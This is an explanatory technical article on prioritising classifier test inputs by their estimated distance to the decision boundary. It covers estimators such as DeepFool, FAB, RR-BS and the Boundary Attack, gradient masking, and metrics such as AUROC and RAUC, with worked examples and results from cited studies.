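# Prioritising test inputs for repair or review by distance to the decision boundary

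## Why test inputs are ranked, and what distance to the boundary means

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a scanned digit to one of the numerals 0 to 9. To find out how often it errs, people run it on inputs outside its training data and compare its answers with the correct classes, called labels, which usually come from a human annotator. Test input prioritisation means ordering the unlabelled inputs so that annotators reach the most useful ones first. One way to do this is to measure how small a change to each input would make the classifier give a different answer, and to put the inputs that need the smallest change at the top.

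The order of test inputs matters because they are much easier to collect than to label. A camera on a test vehicle can record more than a hundred thousand frames in an hour, and a person has to look at each one to label it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, point out that several annotators typically cross-check each label, and that fields such as medical diagnosis require annotators with specialist knowledge. Automation rarely helps because, as Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019) explain in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, a machine that could already produce the right answers would make the neural network unnecessary.

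A team's labelling budget is the number of inputs it can afford to label or check, usually a small fraction of the pool. A ranking is more flexible than a fixed selection because the team will have covered the highest-ranked inputs even if the money runs out early, and can continue down the list if it gets more.

### Scores, boundaries and the size of a change

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 784 dimensions. A neural network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of class j is e^(z_j), where z_j is the logit of class j, divided by the sum of e^(z_k) over all classes k. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax confidence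 is the probability of the predicted class, which is 0.67 in this example. Doubling all the logits would leave the prediction unchanged but raise the confidence to 0.87.

The decision boundary is the set of points in input space where the predicted class changes. Doubling every logit leaves the predicted classes, and therefore the boundary, unchanged. An input's distance from the boundary depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring the size of a change. If one pixel changes by 0.3 and another by −0.4, the Euclidean norm of the change is 0.5, while a norm that counts only the largest change to any pixel gives 0.4.

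The minimum perturbation of an input x is the smallest change r, measured in a chosen norm, for which the model's prediction at x + r differs from its prediction at x. An input is fragile if this change is small. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) measured the change with the Euclidean norm. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) used the largest-pixel-change norm and called its size the robust radius, or input-space margin. The term "boundary distance" covers both measures, provided the norm is stated.

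This definition does not use the true label, so the distance can be computed for unlabelled data. For the same reason, a small distance does not by itself mean that the prediction is wrong.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance to the boundary has an exact formula. The classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input coordinate and b is a constant. It predicts one class when f(x) is positive and the other when f(x) is negative. The boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in higher dimensions.

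Moving the input a distance t along the direction of w changes the score by t times ||w||, the Euclidean length of w, and no other direction changes the score faster. The score has to get from f(x) to zero, so the shortest route has length

|w·x + b| / ||w||

With w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the point x = (3, 1) has a score of 9 + 4 − 5 = 8. The length of w is 5, so the distance from x to the boundary is 8/5 = 1.6. The minimum perturbation is −(8/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.96, −1.28). Adding it to x gives (2.04, −0.28), where the score is exactly zero. This new point is on the boundary but not across it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen their perturbations by 2% to reach the other side.

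Under the largest-change norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance falls to 8/7, or about 1.14. Lowering both coordinates by that amount also brings the score to zero.

In this simple model, ranking inputs by distance gives the same order as ranking them by softmax confidence, because every input's score has the same divisor and confidence rises with the size of the score. The two rankings can differ when there are three or more classes. The distance to the boundary between the predicted class and a rival is then the gap between their logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors, and the distance to the decision boundary is the smallest of these values. Suppose the predicted class's logit is 2 above the runner-up's and 3 above the third-placed class's, and the weight differences have lengths 4 and 10. The distances are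 0.5 and 0.3, so the nearest boundary is with the third-placed class, although its softmax probability is lower than the runner-up's.

In a deep network the boundary curves, no such formula holds, and exact computation is intractable, so practical rankings rest on estimates.

### From support vector machines to deep networks

Labelling points near the decision boundary is an older idea than deep learning. It was developed for the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the hyperplane that has the widest gap to the nearest training points. Those nearest points, called support vectors, are enough to determine the hyperplane. Campbell, Cristianini and Smola reasoned in *Query Learning with Large Margin Classifiers* that training on the support vectors alone would give the same classifier. The support vectors aren't known in advance, so the paper's procedure starts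 with a random labelled subset and then repeatedly requests the label of the point with the smallest |f(x)|.

On an artificial task, deciding whether most of the 20 bits in a string are +1, about 60 of a possible 200 labels were enough to learn the rule. The advantage over random labelling was smaller on another task, where 53% of the data were support vectors instead of 28%, as expected, because less of the data could be left out.

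Tong and Koller (2001), in *Support Vector Machine Active Learning with Applications to Text Classification*, justified the rule using the version space, the set of all hyperplanes that fit the labels collected so far. Each new label eliminates the hyperplanes that would misclassify that point, so a good query cuts the version space roughly in half and eliminates many hyperplanes whichever label comes back. Computing the two halves for every candidate is impractical, but the support vector machine's hyperplane often lies near the middle of the version space, so querying the unlabelled point closest to it cuts the space near the middle. The argument requires that some hyperplane can separate the classes, and it treats the support vector machine's hyperplane as central, which is only approximately true.

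Tong and Chang (2001), in *Support Vector Machine Active Learning for Image Retrieval*, built an image search tool on the same rule. In each round, a user marked twenty images as relevant or not. The first twenty were random, because the rule can be unstable at that stage, and each later set was the twenty images closest to the boundary. After the last round, the tool displayed the images farthest from the boundary on the relevant side, since their classifications were the most trusted.

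Ducoffe and Precioso (2018), in *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, applied the rule to neural networks, using the size of DeepFool's perturbations to approximate the exact distance. They argue that points far from the boundary need no human label as long as the current model already agrees with the best achievable model on those points. That condition fails where the current model is wrong about points far from its boundary.

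### Fragile, wrong, or worth labelling

People use a single ranking to judge up to three properties of an input: whether the prediction is fragile (a small change to the input would flip it), whether the prediction is wrong, and whether adding the input and its label to the training data would improve the model. The ranking works as well as it does because these properties often occur together, but each can occur alone.

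Consider a classifier for handwritten digits:

- **Fragile only.** Someone writes a 4 with the top almost closed, so that it nearly looks like a 9. The model predicts 4, correctly, and a few altered pixels would flip the answer. If the training set already holds hundreds of fours like it, one more label changes next to nothing.
- **Wrong only.** A page goes through the scanner upside down, and a 6 arrives looking like a perfectly ordinary 9. The model predicts 9, far from any boundary. The annotator, who has the paper original, writes down 6. Training on that pair would teach the model that normal nines are sixes.
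- **Worth labelling only.** A 7 has a bar through its stem, a style missing from the training set. The model happens to get this one right by a wide margin. Its label would still help with other barred sevens that the model gets wrong.

If the true label is known, adding a sign to the distance is enough to tell the first two properties apart. Duin and Pekalska (2005), in *Domain based classification*, multiply the distance by +1 when the point is on the correct side of the boundary and by −1 otherwise. The point (3, 1) from the linear example scores +1.6 if its true class is the positive one and −1.6 if not. They proposed judging a classifier by the most negative value in its test set, so that one mistake far from the boundary counts for more than many mistakes close to it. Without labels, a ranking can use only the unsigned distance of 1.6, so it places the point in the same position whether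 or not the classifier is right.

Confusing the properties wastes labelling budget. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, describe how ranking by confidence puts the model's confident errors late and uses up labels early on correct predictions with low confidence. Ranking by distance can fail in the same two ways.

### Measuring a ranking

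Four measures recur in this literature, and all score a ranking by where the wrong predictions appear in it. To show how they work, the example below ranks six inputs from the smallest boundary distance to the largest. Three of the six predictions are wrong.

| Rank | Boundary distance | Prediction | Errors found so far | Errors found by a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | wrong | 1 | 1 |
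| 2 | 0.2 | correct | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | wrong | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.7 | correct | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.1 | correct | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 1.6 | wrong | 3 | 3 |

**RAUC** is the area under the curve of errors found, divided by the same area for a perfect ranking. The running counts add up to 11 here and to 15 for the perfect ranking, so RAUC is 11/15, or 0.73. For N inputs and N′ errors, the perfect total is N × N′ − N′(N′ − 1)/2, which Liu and colleagues use as the denominator.

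A score of 0.73 is only slightly better than random order would achieve. In a random order, each error contributes 3.5 to the total on average, which makes 10.5 in all and a RAUC of 0.70. This baseline rises with the model's error rate. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, random order scored 0.513 for a digit classifier with 98.9% accuracy and 0.650 for an image classifier with 54.8%. RAUC values from different models are therefore hard to compare without their random baselines.

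**AUROC** is the chance that the score ranks a random wrong prediction as more suspect than a random correct one. Pairing each of the three errors with each of the three correct predictions gives nine pairs. The error ranks first in five of them, so AUROC is 5/9, or about 0.56. A random ranking always has an expected AUROC of 0.5. It is easier to see from AUROC than from RAUC that this ranking is poor.

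**FPR95** is the share of correct predictions that people would have to flag in order to catch 95% of the wrong ones. With three errors, catching 95% means catching all three, and the last is at rank 6. That single error, far from the boundary, raises FPR95 to 100%, because every correct prediction is flagged before it is reached. The effect is milder on large test sets but does not go away. For one network with 97.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Yan and Weng measured an AUROC of 0.898 and an FPR95 of 58.7% for softmax confidence.

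**AURC** suits cases where people accept some predictions and set the rest aside for review. Predictions are accepted one at a time, safest first, and AURC is the average of the error rates among those accepted after each step. Lower is better. Starting from rank 6, the safest, the error rates are 1/1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4, 2/5 and 3/6, which average 0.54. A perfect ranking of the same six would still score 0.19 because half the predictions are wrong, so AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well as the quality of the ranking.

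None of the four shows whether an input is worth labelling. Finding that out requires retraining the model and testing it again, and the result can differ from what the error-finding scores suggest. Byun and colleagues retrained and tested four digit classifiers. They ranked new handwritten digits by the entropy of the softmax output, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes, and added the top 600 to each model's training data. For comparison, they also retrained each model with 600 randomly chosen digits instead.

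| Model | RAUC of the ranking | Accuracy after adding the top 600 | Accuracy after adding a random 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.948 | 97.95% | 97.48% |
| B | 0.911 | 96.78% | 95.66% |
| C | 0.893 | 94.65% | 95.02% |
| D | 0.879 | 89.93% | 90.57% |

The ranking found errors well in all four models, but random inputs were better training data than highly ranked ones for C and D, the two models with the lowest accuracy on the new digits before retraining. The differences are small, and retraining took too many resources for Byun and colleagues to repeat it often enough for a statistical test. They tentatively suggest that a model that already generalises well gains from corner cases, while a weaker one still has more to learn from ordinary examples.

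## How the minimum perturbation is estimated

Dividing a score by the length of a weight vector gives the exact distance for a linear classifier because its weights are the same for every input. In a deep network, the effective weights depend on the input. Many networks alternate linear steps with ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. While every ReLU stays in the same state, passing or blocking, the whole network is a linear function and the formula holds. A large enough change to the input switches some ReLUs, which changes the linear function. A network with 100 ReLUs has up to 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations of states, and the nearest boundary point may belong to any of them.

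Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, describe finding the minimum perturbation as NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly ln n of the true minimum, where n is the number of neurons. For 1,000 neurons, that factor is about 7.

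### Upper and lower bounds

The size of any change that flips the prediction is an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, because the change must cross the boundary. Algorithms that search for such changes come mostly from security research, where they are called adversarial attacks. A failed search does not prove that no small change exists, since a better algorithm might find one.

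A lower bound needs a proof that no change up to a given size ε flips the prediction. Programs that look for such proofs are called verifiers. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a change that flips the prediction. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced one for ReLU networks and applied it to the prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) could handle a network with more than 100,000 units.

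A verifier returns yes or no for one value of ε, so finding the distance takes several calls. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses binary search. The search starts with a range of 0 to 0.256, measured as the largest change to any input value, and halves it until it is narrower than 0.001, which takes nine calls. On a digit classifier with only 100 neurons, each call to a complete verifier took 11 seconds on average. One image therefore takes about 100 seconds, and the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, would take more than eleven days.

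Incomplete verifiers are faster. They compute a region guaranteed to contain every output the network could produce for changes up to ε. If the predicted class scores highest everywhere in that region, the distance must be greater than ε. If it doesn't, the verifier returns "unknown", because the region also contains outputs that no real input produces. The largest ε that passes is a lower bound on the distance. On the same small network, an incomplete verifier took less than a second per call, and its non-zero bounds were between 44% and 100% of the exact distance. For a larger convolutional network, Liu, Chen and colleagues could not obtain exact distances after several days of computation.

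Verifiers have improved since then, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds with a search that splits hard cases into smaller ones. The rules allow six hours for a set of related problems, or 3.6 minutes per image for 100 images with one ε each. In the worst case, the computation needed for complete verification still grows exponentially with network size (*Cascading Robustness Verification*, 2026). Because of rounding, two programs running the same network can also predict different classes for an input very close to the boundary.

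Lower and upper bounds can sometimes settle the order of two inputs without an exact distance for either. If one input's distance is between 0.02 and 0.05 and another's is between 0.06 and 0.09, the first is more fragile. If the other's is between 0.03 and 0.04, the order is unknown. In practice, rankings rarely use both bounds and instead rely on an upper bound alone or an estimate that is not a bound.

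### DeepFool

DeepFool finds an upper bound by applying the linear formula repeatedly, with gradients in place of the fixed weights. The gradient of a logit lists how fast the logit changes as each pixel changes. Computing it takes a backward pass, which works through the network from output to input, while an ordinary prediction takes a forward pass. The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute every class's logit and its gradient at the current point.
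2. For each rival class, divide the gap between its logit and the predicted class's logit by the length of the difference between their gradients. This would be the distance to the boundary with that class if the network were linear.
3. Move to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. If the original class still wins, repeat from the new point with fresh gradients.
5. Add up the moves and lengthen the total by 2%, as in the linear case.

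For the largest-change norm, the divisor changes in the same way as for a linear classifier.

For example, suppose a classifier takes a single number x and assigns the class by the sign of the score f(x) = x² − 2. At x = 3 the score is 7 and the slope is 6, so the first move is 7/6, or 1.17, and leads to x = 1.83. The score is still positive there, so DeepFool repeats the step. Two more rounds lead to 1.462 and then 1.415, just short of the boundary at √2 = 1.414. DeepFool then lengthens the total move by 2%, which takes x across the boundary to 1.383. Its estimate of the distance is therefore 1.617, while the true distance is 1.586. The first move alone would have given an estimate about a quarter too low, because the slope becomes shallower towards the boundary.

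Unlike a single input number, an image can move in thousands of directions. Each round of DeepFool takes the shortest route from the current point, not from the original image, so the combined route can be longer than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore do not guarantee that the result is the minimum. In their experiments, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds, and its perturbations were on average a fifth of the size of those from the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in a single step. That comparison favours DeepFool, because they ran the fast gradient sign method with one step size for the whole dataset, large enough to flip 90% of the inputs, and many inputs would have flipped with a smaller step.

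Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, found closer boundary points with a modified DeepFool that makes only a quarter of each move before recomputing the gradients, though this takes more rounds. DeepFool can also fail to find any small change that changes the prediction. When this happened, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, added random noise to the image and tried again until the attack succeeded.

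### FAB

Croce and Hein designed the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, to stay closer to the original image. It uses the same linear approximation as DeepFool. In each round, FAB finds two points on the approximate boundary, the one nearest the current position and the one nearest the original image, and moves to a weighted average of them. DeepFool stops when the prediction changes, but FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues, so it can follow the boundary to closer points. It ends with a short search along the line between the original image and the best point found. FAB can also restart from random points near the original.

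Croce and Hein compared attacks by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that the attack fails to flip within a given size of change. A better attack gives a lower figure. They tested six networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at five sizes of change, measured by the largest change to any pixel value. Average robust accuracy was 58.8% with DeepFool and 45.5% with FAB using 100 restarts. In the worst case, DeepFool's figure was 78 percentage points above the best attack's, so DeepFool had greatly overestimated the distance for most of that network's inputs. Four of the six networks had been trained on perturbed inputs to make them harder to fool (adversarial training), and the gap may be smaller for ordinary networks.

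### Binary search along one direction

Yan and Weng wanted an estimate fast enough to use on every prediction. Their RR-BS algorithm chooses one direction at the start and measures the distance to the boundary along it.

The direction d comes from the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a chosen class. Training uses the true label as that class, but RR-BS uses the predicted class, so it works on unlabelled inputs. One backward pass shows whether raising each pixel's value would raise or lower the loss. The direction has a +1 for each pixel where it would raise the loss and a −1 for each pixel where it would lower it. Moving the image by r times d changes every pixel by exactly r, so the change has size r in the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any pixel.

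The algorithm then doubles r until the prediction changes. Suppose the prediction is the same at 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 but different at 0.008. The crossing is between 0.004 and 0.008, so the next test is at 0.006. If the prediction has changed there, the search continues between 0.004 and 0.006, and otherwise between 0.006 and 0.008. Yan and Weng allow 25 forward passes per image for the doubling and halving together. The direction never changes, so a single backward pass is enough.

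The estimate can exceed the true minimum for two reasons. The boundary may be closer in another direction, or the line may enter another class and leave it again between two tested points. Yan and Weng also tried a slower version that replaces the single step with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and keeps the total perturbation within the allowed size.

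### A one-step linear estimate

RR-Fast uses the same direction as RR-BS but replaces the search with a calculation. It needs the logits at the original image and at one more point, a step of 0.01 along d. For each class, the change in the logit divided by 0.01 gives a slope. If the logits kept changing at these rates, class i would draw level with the predicted class at the step size t for which

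logit of i + t × slope of i = logit of predicted class + t × slope of predicted class

Collecting the terms in t gives

t = (logit of predicted class − logit of i) / (slope of i − slope of predicted class)

The numerator is never negative, because the predicted class has the largest logit. If the denominator is zero or negative, the logit of class i is not catching up with that of the predicted class, so class i is excluded. The estimated distance is the smallest t among the remaining classes. Yan and Weng print the denominator with the opposite sign. This must be a mistake, because they discard negative values, and with that sign they would discard every class that is catching up.

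In the following example the model predicts class A.

| Class | Logit at the image | Logit after a step of 0.01 | Slope | Draws level with A at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.9 | −10 | |
| B | 2 | 2.05 | 5 | 1/15 = 0.067 |
| C | 1 | 1.3 | 30 | 2/40 = 0.05 |

The estimated distance is 0.05, and the nearest boundary is again with the third-placed class, as in the earlier linear example.

RR-Fast takes two forward passes and one backward pass. It never checks whether the prediction changes at the estimated distance, so its estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Its step of 0.01 is also long compared with many of the distances it estimates. For an ordinarily trained network that Yan and Weng examined, the median distance was about 0.0009 for correct predictions and 0.0002 for wrong ones. For inputs like these, RR-Fast averages the slope over a step that lies mostly beyond the boundary.

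### When only the predicted class is available

DeepFool, FAB, RR-BS and RR-Fast all need gradients, which are available only to someone with access to the inside of the model. A team testing a commercial model over the internet may see nothing but the predicted class. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, developed the Boundary Attack for this situation. It starts far away, on the other side of the boundary, and works inwards:

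1. Draw random pixel values until the model gives the resulting image a different class from the original.
2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original image.
3. If the class is still different from the original's, take a small step towards the original. Keep the new point if the class remains different, and otherwise try another random direction.
4. Adjust the step lengths. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the far side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long.
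5. Stop when the steps towards the original have shrunk almost to nothing.

The distance from the original input to the last point kept is an upper bound on the minimum perturbation. Brendel and colleagues found that these bounds were about as tight as those from gradient methods. For ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, the median Euclidean distance was about 15% larger than DeepFool's, and for their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks it was slightly smaller. Ten runs on one image ended in two different places, at similar distances from the original.

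The Boundary Attack needs far more computation than DeepFool. On ResNet-50, it used about 1.2 million forward passes per image, while DeepFool used 7 forward and 37 backward passes. At that rate, ranking 10,000 images with the Boundary Attack would take about 12 billion forward passes. Brendel and colleagues point out that the distance falls quickly at first, so a team could stop much earlier and accept a looser bound.

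### Speed and accuracy compared

Yan and Weng timed several estimators on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each one separated wrong predictions from correct ones. The last column below converts each estimator's speed into the time it would need for 100,000 images of the same size (32 by 32 pixels).

| Score | Images per second | AUROC | Time for 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 952 | 0.937 | 1.8 minutes |
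| RR-Fast | 825 | 0.957 | 2.0 minutes |
| RR-BS | 60 | 0.959 | 28 minutes |
| FAB | 18 | 0.963 | 1.6 hours |
| RR-BS with PGD | 9 | 0.965 | 3.1 hours |
| DeepFool | 6 | 0.958 | 4.6 hours |

The network was trained with RAT, Yan and Weng's method, which pushes correct predictions away from the boundary and pulls wrong ones towards it. This makes distance a better guide to errors. With ordinary training, the same type of network scored an AUROC of 0.926 under RR-BS.

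The AUROCs of the five distance estimates are within 0.008 of each other. Each is an average over three runs, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.003 to 0.004 for most methods, so their order is uncertain. The methods differ much more in speed, with RR-Fast about 47 times as fast as FAB and 137 times as fast as DeepFool.

Yan and Weng's softmax score adjusts the input, which takes a backward pass. Plain softmax confidence needs only a forward pass, so it would be faster than RR-Fast by a wider margin. DeepFool was the slowest method, which is surprising because Croce and Hein found it much faster than FAB. The difference probably comes from the software, such as whether it processes images one at a time or in batches.

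### Why a rough estimate can be enough

A ranking depends only on the order of the distances, so an estimator that doubled every distance would leave it unchanged. Errors change the ranking only when they differ enough between two inputs to reverse their order. For finding mistakes, a reversal matters only if one of the two predictions is wrong and the other is correct.

On their small digit classifier, Liu, Chen and colleagues found an average lower bound of 0.0227 for correct predictions and 0.0056 for wrong ones, a ratio of about four, although these averages come from only ten inputs of each kind. An estimate that lies between 44% and 100% of the true distance can distort the ratio between two inputs by a factor of 2.3 at most. That is not enough to reverse a fourfold difference, but individual inputs vary around the averages, so some will still swap places in the ranking.

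Estimates also tend to be most reliable for the most fragile inputs, which go to the top of the list. Mouton compared a one-step linear estimate with the modified DeepFool on 500 images per network. The two agreed closely when the distance was small, but the one-step estimate became too high or too low as the distance grew. Over a short distance, the network has less room to depart from its linear approximation.

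Mouton also tested whether more precise distance estimates helped to rank models by their accuracy on new data. The average rank correlation (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.24 with the one-step estimate, 0.26 with full DeepFool moves and 0.19 with the more precise quarter-length moves. This only weakly supports using rough estimates, because the test ranked models rather than inputs and all three methods predicted accuracy poorly.

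Some rough estimates work better than others. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that CLEVER, which estimates the distance to the decision boundary from sampled gradients, separated correct from wrong predictions less clearly than their verified bounds did.

### When vanishing gradients make a fragile input look safe

Errors that affect only some inputs are more serious. RR-BS and RR-Fast take their direction from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. This gradient is a sum over the rival classes, where each term is the rival's probability multiplied by the difference between the gradient of its logit and that of the predicted class's logit. When the model is extremely confident, the rivals' probabilities are close to zero, and so is the gradient.

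Only the signs of the gradient matter, so a small gradient does no harm unless the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 200, for example, turns logits of 3, 2 and 1 into 600, 400 and 200. The runner-up's probability falls from 0.24 to about 10^−87, which standard 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The gradient is then zero for every pixel, and so is the direction. Doubling r in RR-BS never moves the image, and RR-Fast finds no class that is catching up. Both would place the input at the safe end of the ranking, although the boundary has not moved.

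The inputs at risk of a vanished gradient are those with the most extreme confidence. If the model misclassifies one of these inputs and it lies close to the boundary, a distance ranking should prioritise it even though a confidence ranking puts it last. But if the gradient has vanished, the distance ranking puts it last too.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network that other researchers had designed to resist attacks. They allowed changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel. PGD on the cross-entropy loss left a robust accuracy of 90.2%. Dividing the network's logits by a million doesn't change any prediction, but it let the same attack cut robust accuracy to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with larger steps. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling. FAB uses the differences between logits and the gradients of those differences, and multiplying all the logits by a constant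 changes both in the same proportion.

DeepFool also avoids vanishing gradients if it runs on logits. Mickisch and colleagues describe it using softmax probabilities, whose gradients vanish when the model is very confident. For RR-BS and RR-Fast, dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss can restore the gradient. Yan and Weng include such a constant, called the temperature, and report that their results depend little on its value.

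Vanishing gradients are one form of gradient masking, which is anything that hides a model's useful gradients. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, also list operations that have no proper gradient or that involve randomness. Rescaling the logits does not help with these.

The Boundary Attack avoids the problem because it uses no gradients. Brendel and colleagues tested it on networks trained by defensive distillation, which also greatly enlarges the logits. The gradient-sign attack failed on these networks, but the Boundary Attack still found changes that flipped the prediction. The median distance was 8% longer than for the ordinary network on MNIST and about 50% longer on CIFAR-10. The Boundary Attack is too slow to rank a large test set, but a team can run it on a small sample of the inputs that a faster method has ranked as safest,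 to check whether any are close to the boundary.

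## Whether a small distance predicts a wrong answer

Boundary distance is defined without the true label, so a small distance can predict a wrong answer only if mistakes tend to fall near the boundary. A simple example gives a reason to expect this. Suppose inputs are single numbers spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the correct class changes at 5. A model that has learned the task fairly well puts its boundary at 5.3. It misclassifies only the inputs between 5 and 5.3, so every mistake is within 0.3 of the model's boundary, while correct predictions can be as far as 5.3 away.

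The inputs between 5.3 and 5.6 are equally close to the boundary, and the model gets them right, so only half of the most fragile inputs are errors. The argument also depends on the model's boundary being close to the true one everywhere. If the model is wrong about a whole region, some of its errors will be far from the model's boundary.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested part of this argument on a highly nonlinear image task with a known true boundary. The model's test errors tended to lie close to the true boundary, on images that people also found harder. But small changes that fooled the model existed almost everywhere, including next to easy images. About 90% of these adversarial errors disappeared when the changed image had to remain one that the task could produce. A distance that allows any change to the pixels may therefore mostly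 measure how close an input is to parts of the model's boundary that have little to do with the true one. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a distance still predicts errors.

Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images were significantly closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. They attributed this to the training loss, which penalises wrong answers and so moves the boundary towards the misclassified images and eventually past many of them. Those images are then classified correctly but are still very close to the boundary. Training therefore keeps adding fragile images to the correct group, which makes the two groups harder to separate by distance.

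### An exact test on DNA reads

Karr, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure of Classifier Boundaries*, studied a classifier whose boundary they could check exactly. It assigns each DNA read, a string of 101 letters, to one of three virus genomes. It uses the frequencies of three-letter sequences to compute how probable the read would be under each genome, then picks the genome that gives the highest probability. Karr and colleagues simulated 5,869 reads, so they knew the true source of each, and the classifier got 81.55% right.

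Each position in a read can hold A, C, G, T or N (for an unreadable letter), so 404 other reads differ from that read in exactly one position. A read is on the boundary if the classifier assigns at least one of these neighbours to a different genome.

| Prediction | On the boundary | Not on the boundary | Share on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 699 | 382 | 64.66% |
| Correct | 1,092 | 3,696 | 22.81% |

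A reviewer who checked all 1,791 boundary reads would find 699 errors, about twice as many as in a random sample of the same size. They would also check 1,092 correct predictions and miss the other 382 errors. The error rate is 39% among boundary reads and 9% among the rest, so even here most fragile predictions are correct.

Karr and colleagues also scored each read by how many of its neighbours receive the same class as the read. Low scores predicted errors, but the score performed almost identically to the classifier's own probability for its chosen genome as a way to decide which predictions to accept. Computing the score takes 405 runs of the classifier instead of one, although a sample of about 20 neighbours was enough to estimate it with a relative error of 5%. The score is more useful for classifiers that output no probability.

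### Distances in an image classifier

Yan and Weng measured distance to the decision boundary in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, as the largest change to any pixel. The median distance was 8.91 × 10⁻⁴ for correct predictions, about five times the median of 1.67 × 10⁻⁴ for wrong ones. Using distance to tell wrong predictions from correct ones gave an AUROC of 0.829.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, both medians are less than a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, which is 1/255, or about 0.004. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, doubt that distances mean much in networks so fragile that an attacker can flip every prediction. Their doubt is reasonable if the aim is to find inputs that an attacker could exploit, since every input is exploitable, but the order of the distances still gave some information about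 which predictions were wrong.

### Separating the score from the training method

Most of Yan and Weng's main results combine the distance score with their training method, RAT (Radius Aware Training). RAT builds on adversarial training, which slightly perturbs each training image to raise the loss and trains the network on the perturbed version. RAT does this only for images that the network currently classifies correctly. It perturbs misclassified images to lower the loss, so a mistake adds little to the loss if a small change to the image would correct it. RAT limits the perturbations to 0.001 per pixel and adds the resulting loss to the ordinary one.

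The CIFAR-10 results for WRN-28, a larger network, make it possible to separate the two effects. The distances come from RR-BS, the binary search along one direction. ODIN is a variant of softmax confidence that divides the logits by a constant and slightly changes the input to raise the confidence. The AURC values are multiplied by 1,000.

| Training | Score | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Softmax confidence | 0.898 | 4.43 |
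| Ordinary | ODIN | 0.913 | 3.48 |
| Ordinary | Distance | 0.926 | 4.08 |
| RAT | Softmax confidence | 0.937 | 2.36 |
| RAT | Distance | 0.959 | 1.60 |

Switching from softmax confidence to distance on the ordinary network raises AUROC by 0.028, while keeping softmax confidence and training with RAT raises it by 0.039. RAT has a far larger effect than distance on AURC, improving it by 2.07 compared with 0.35. Someone who has to work with an existing model can change only the score, so only the first three rows are relevant to them.

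Distance has the best AUROC in that comparison, but ODIN has the better AURC. AURC gives extra weight to errors among the predictions ranked safest, so distance probably left more errors there than ODIN did. ODIN needs more tuning, though. Yan and Weng chose its two settings using labels for a fifth of the test images, while distance has one setting and is less sensitive to its value.

The advantage of distance over confidence also shrinks on harder datasets. The next table compares the two scores on the same RAT-trained networks, so the difference cannot come from the training method. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, and ImageNet has larger ones.

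| Dataset | Classes | Network | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | WRN-28 | 0.9373 | 0.9585 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-110 | 0.9412 | 0.9480 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | WRN-28 | 0.8935 | 0.8928 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | ResNet-110 | 0.8693 | 0.8635 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | ResNet-50 | 0.8679 | 0.8465 |

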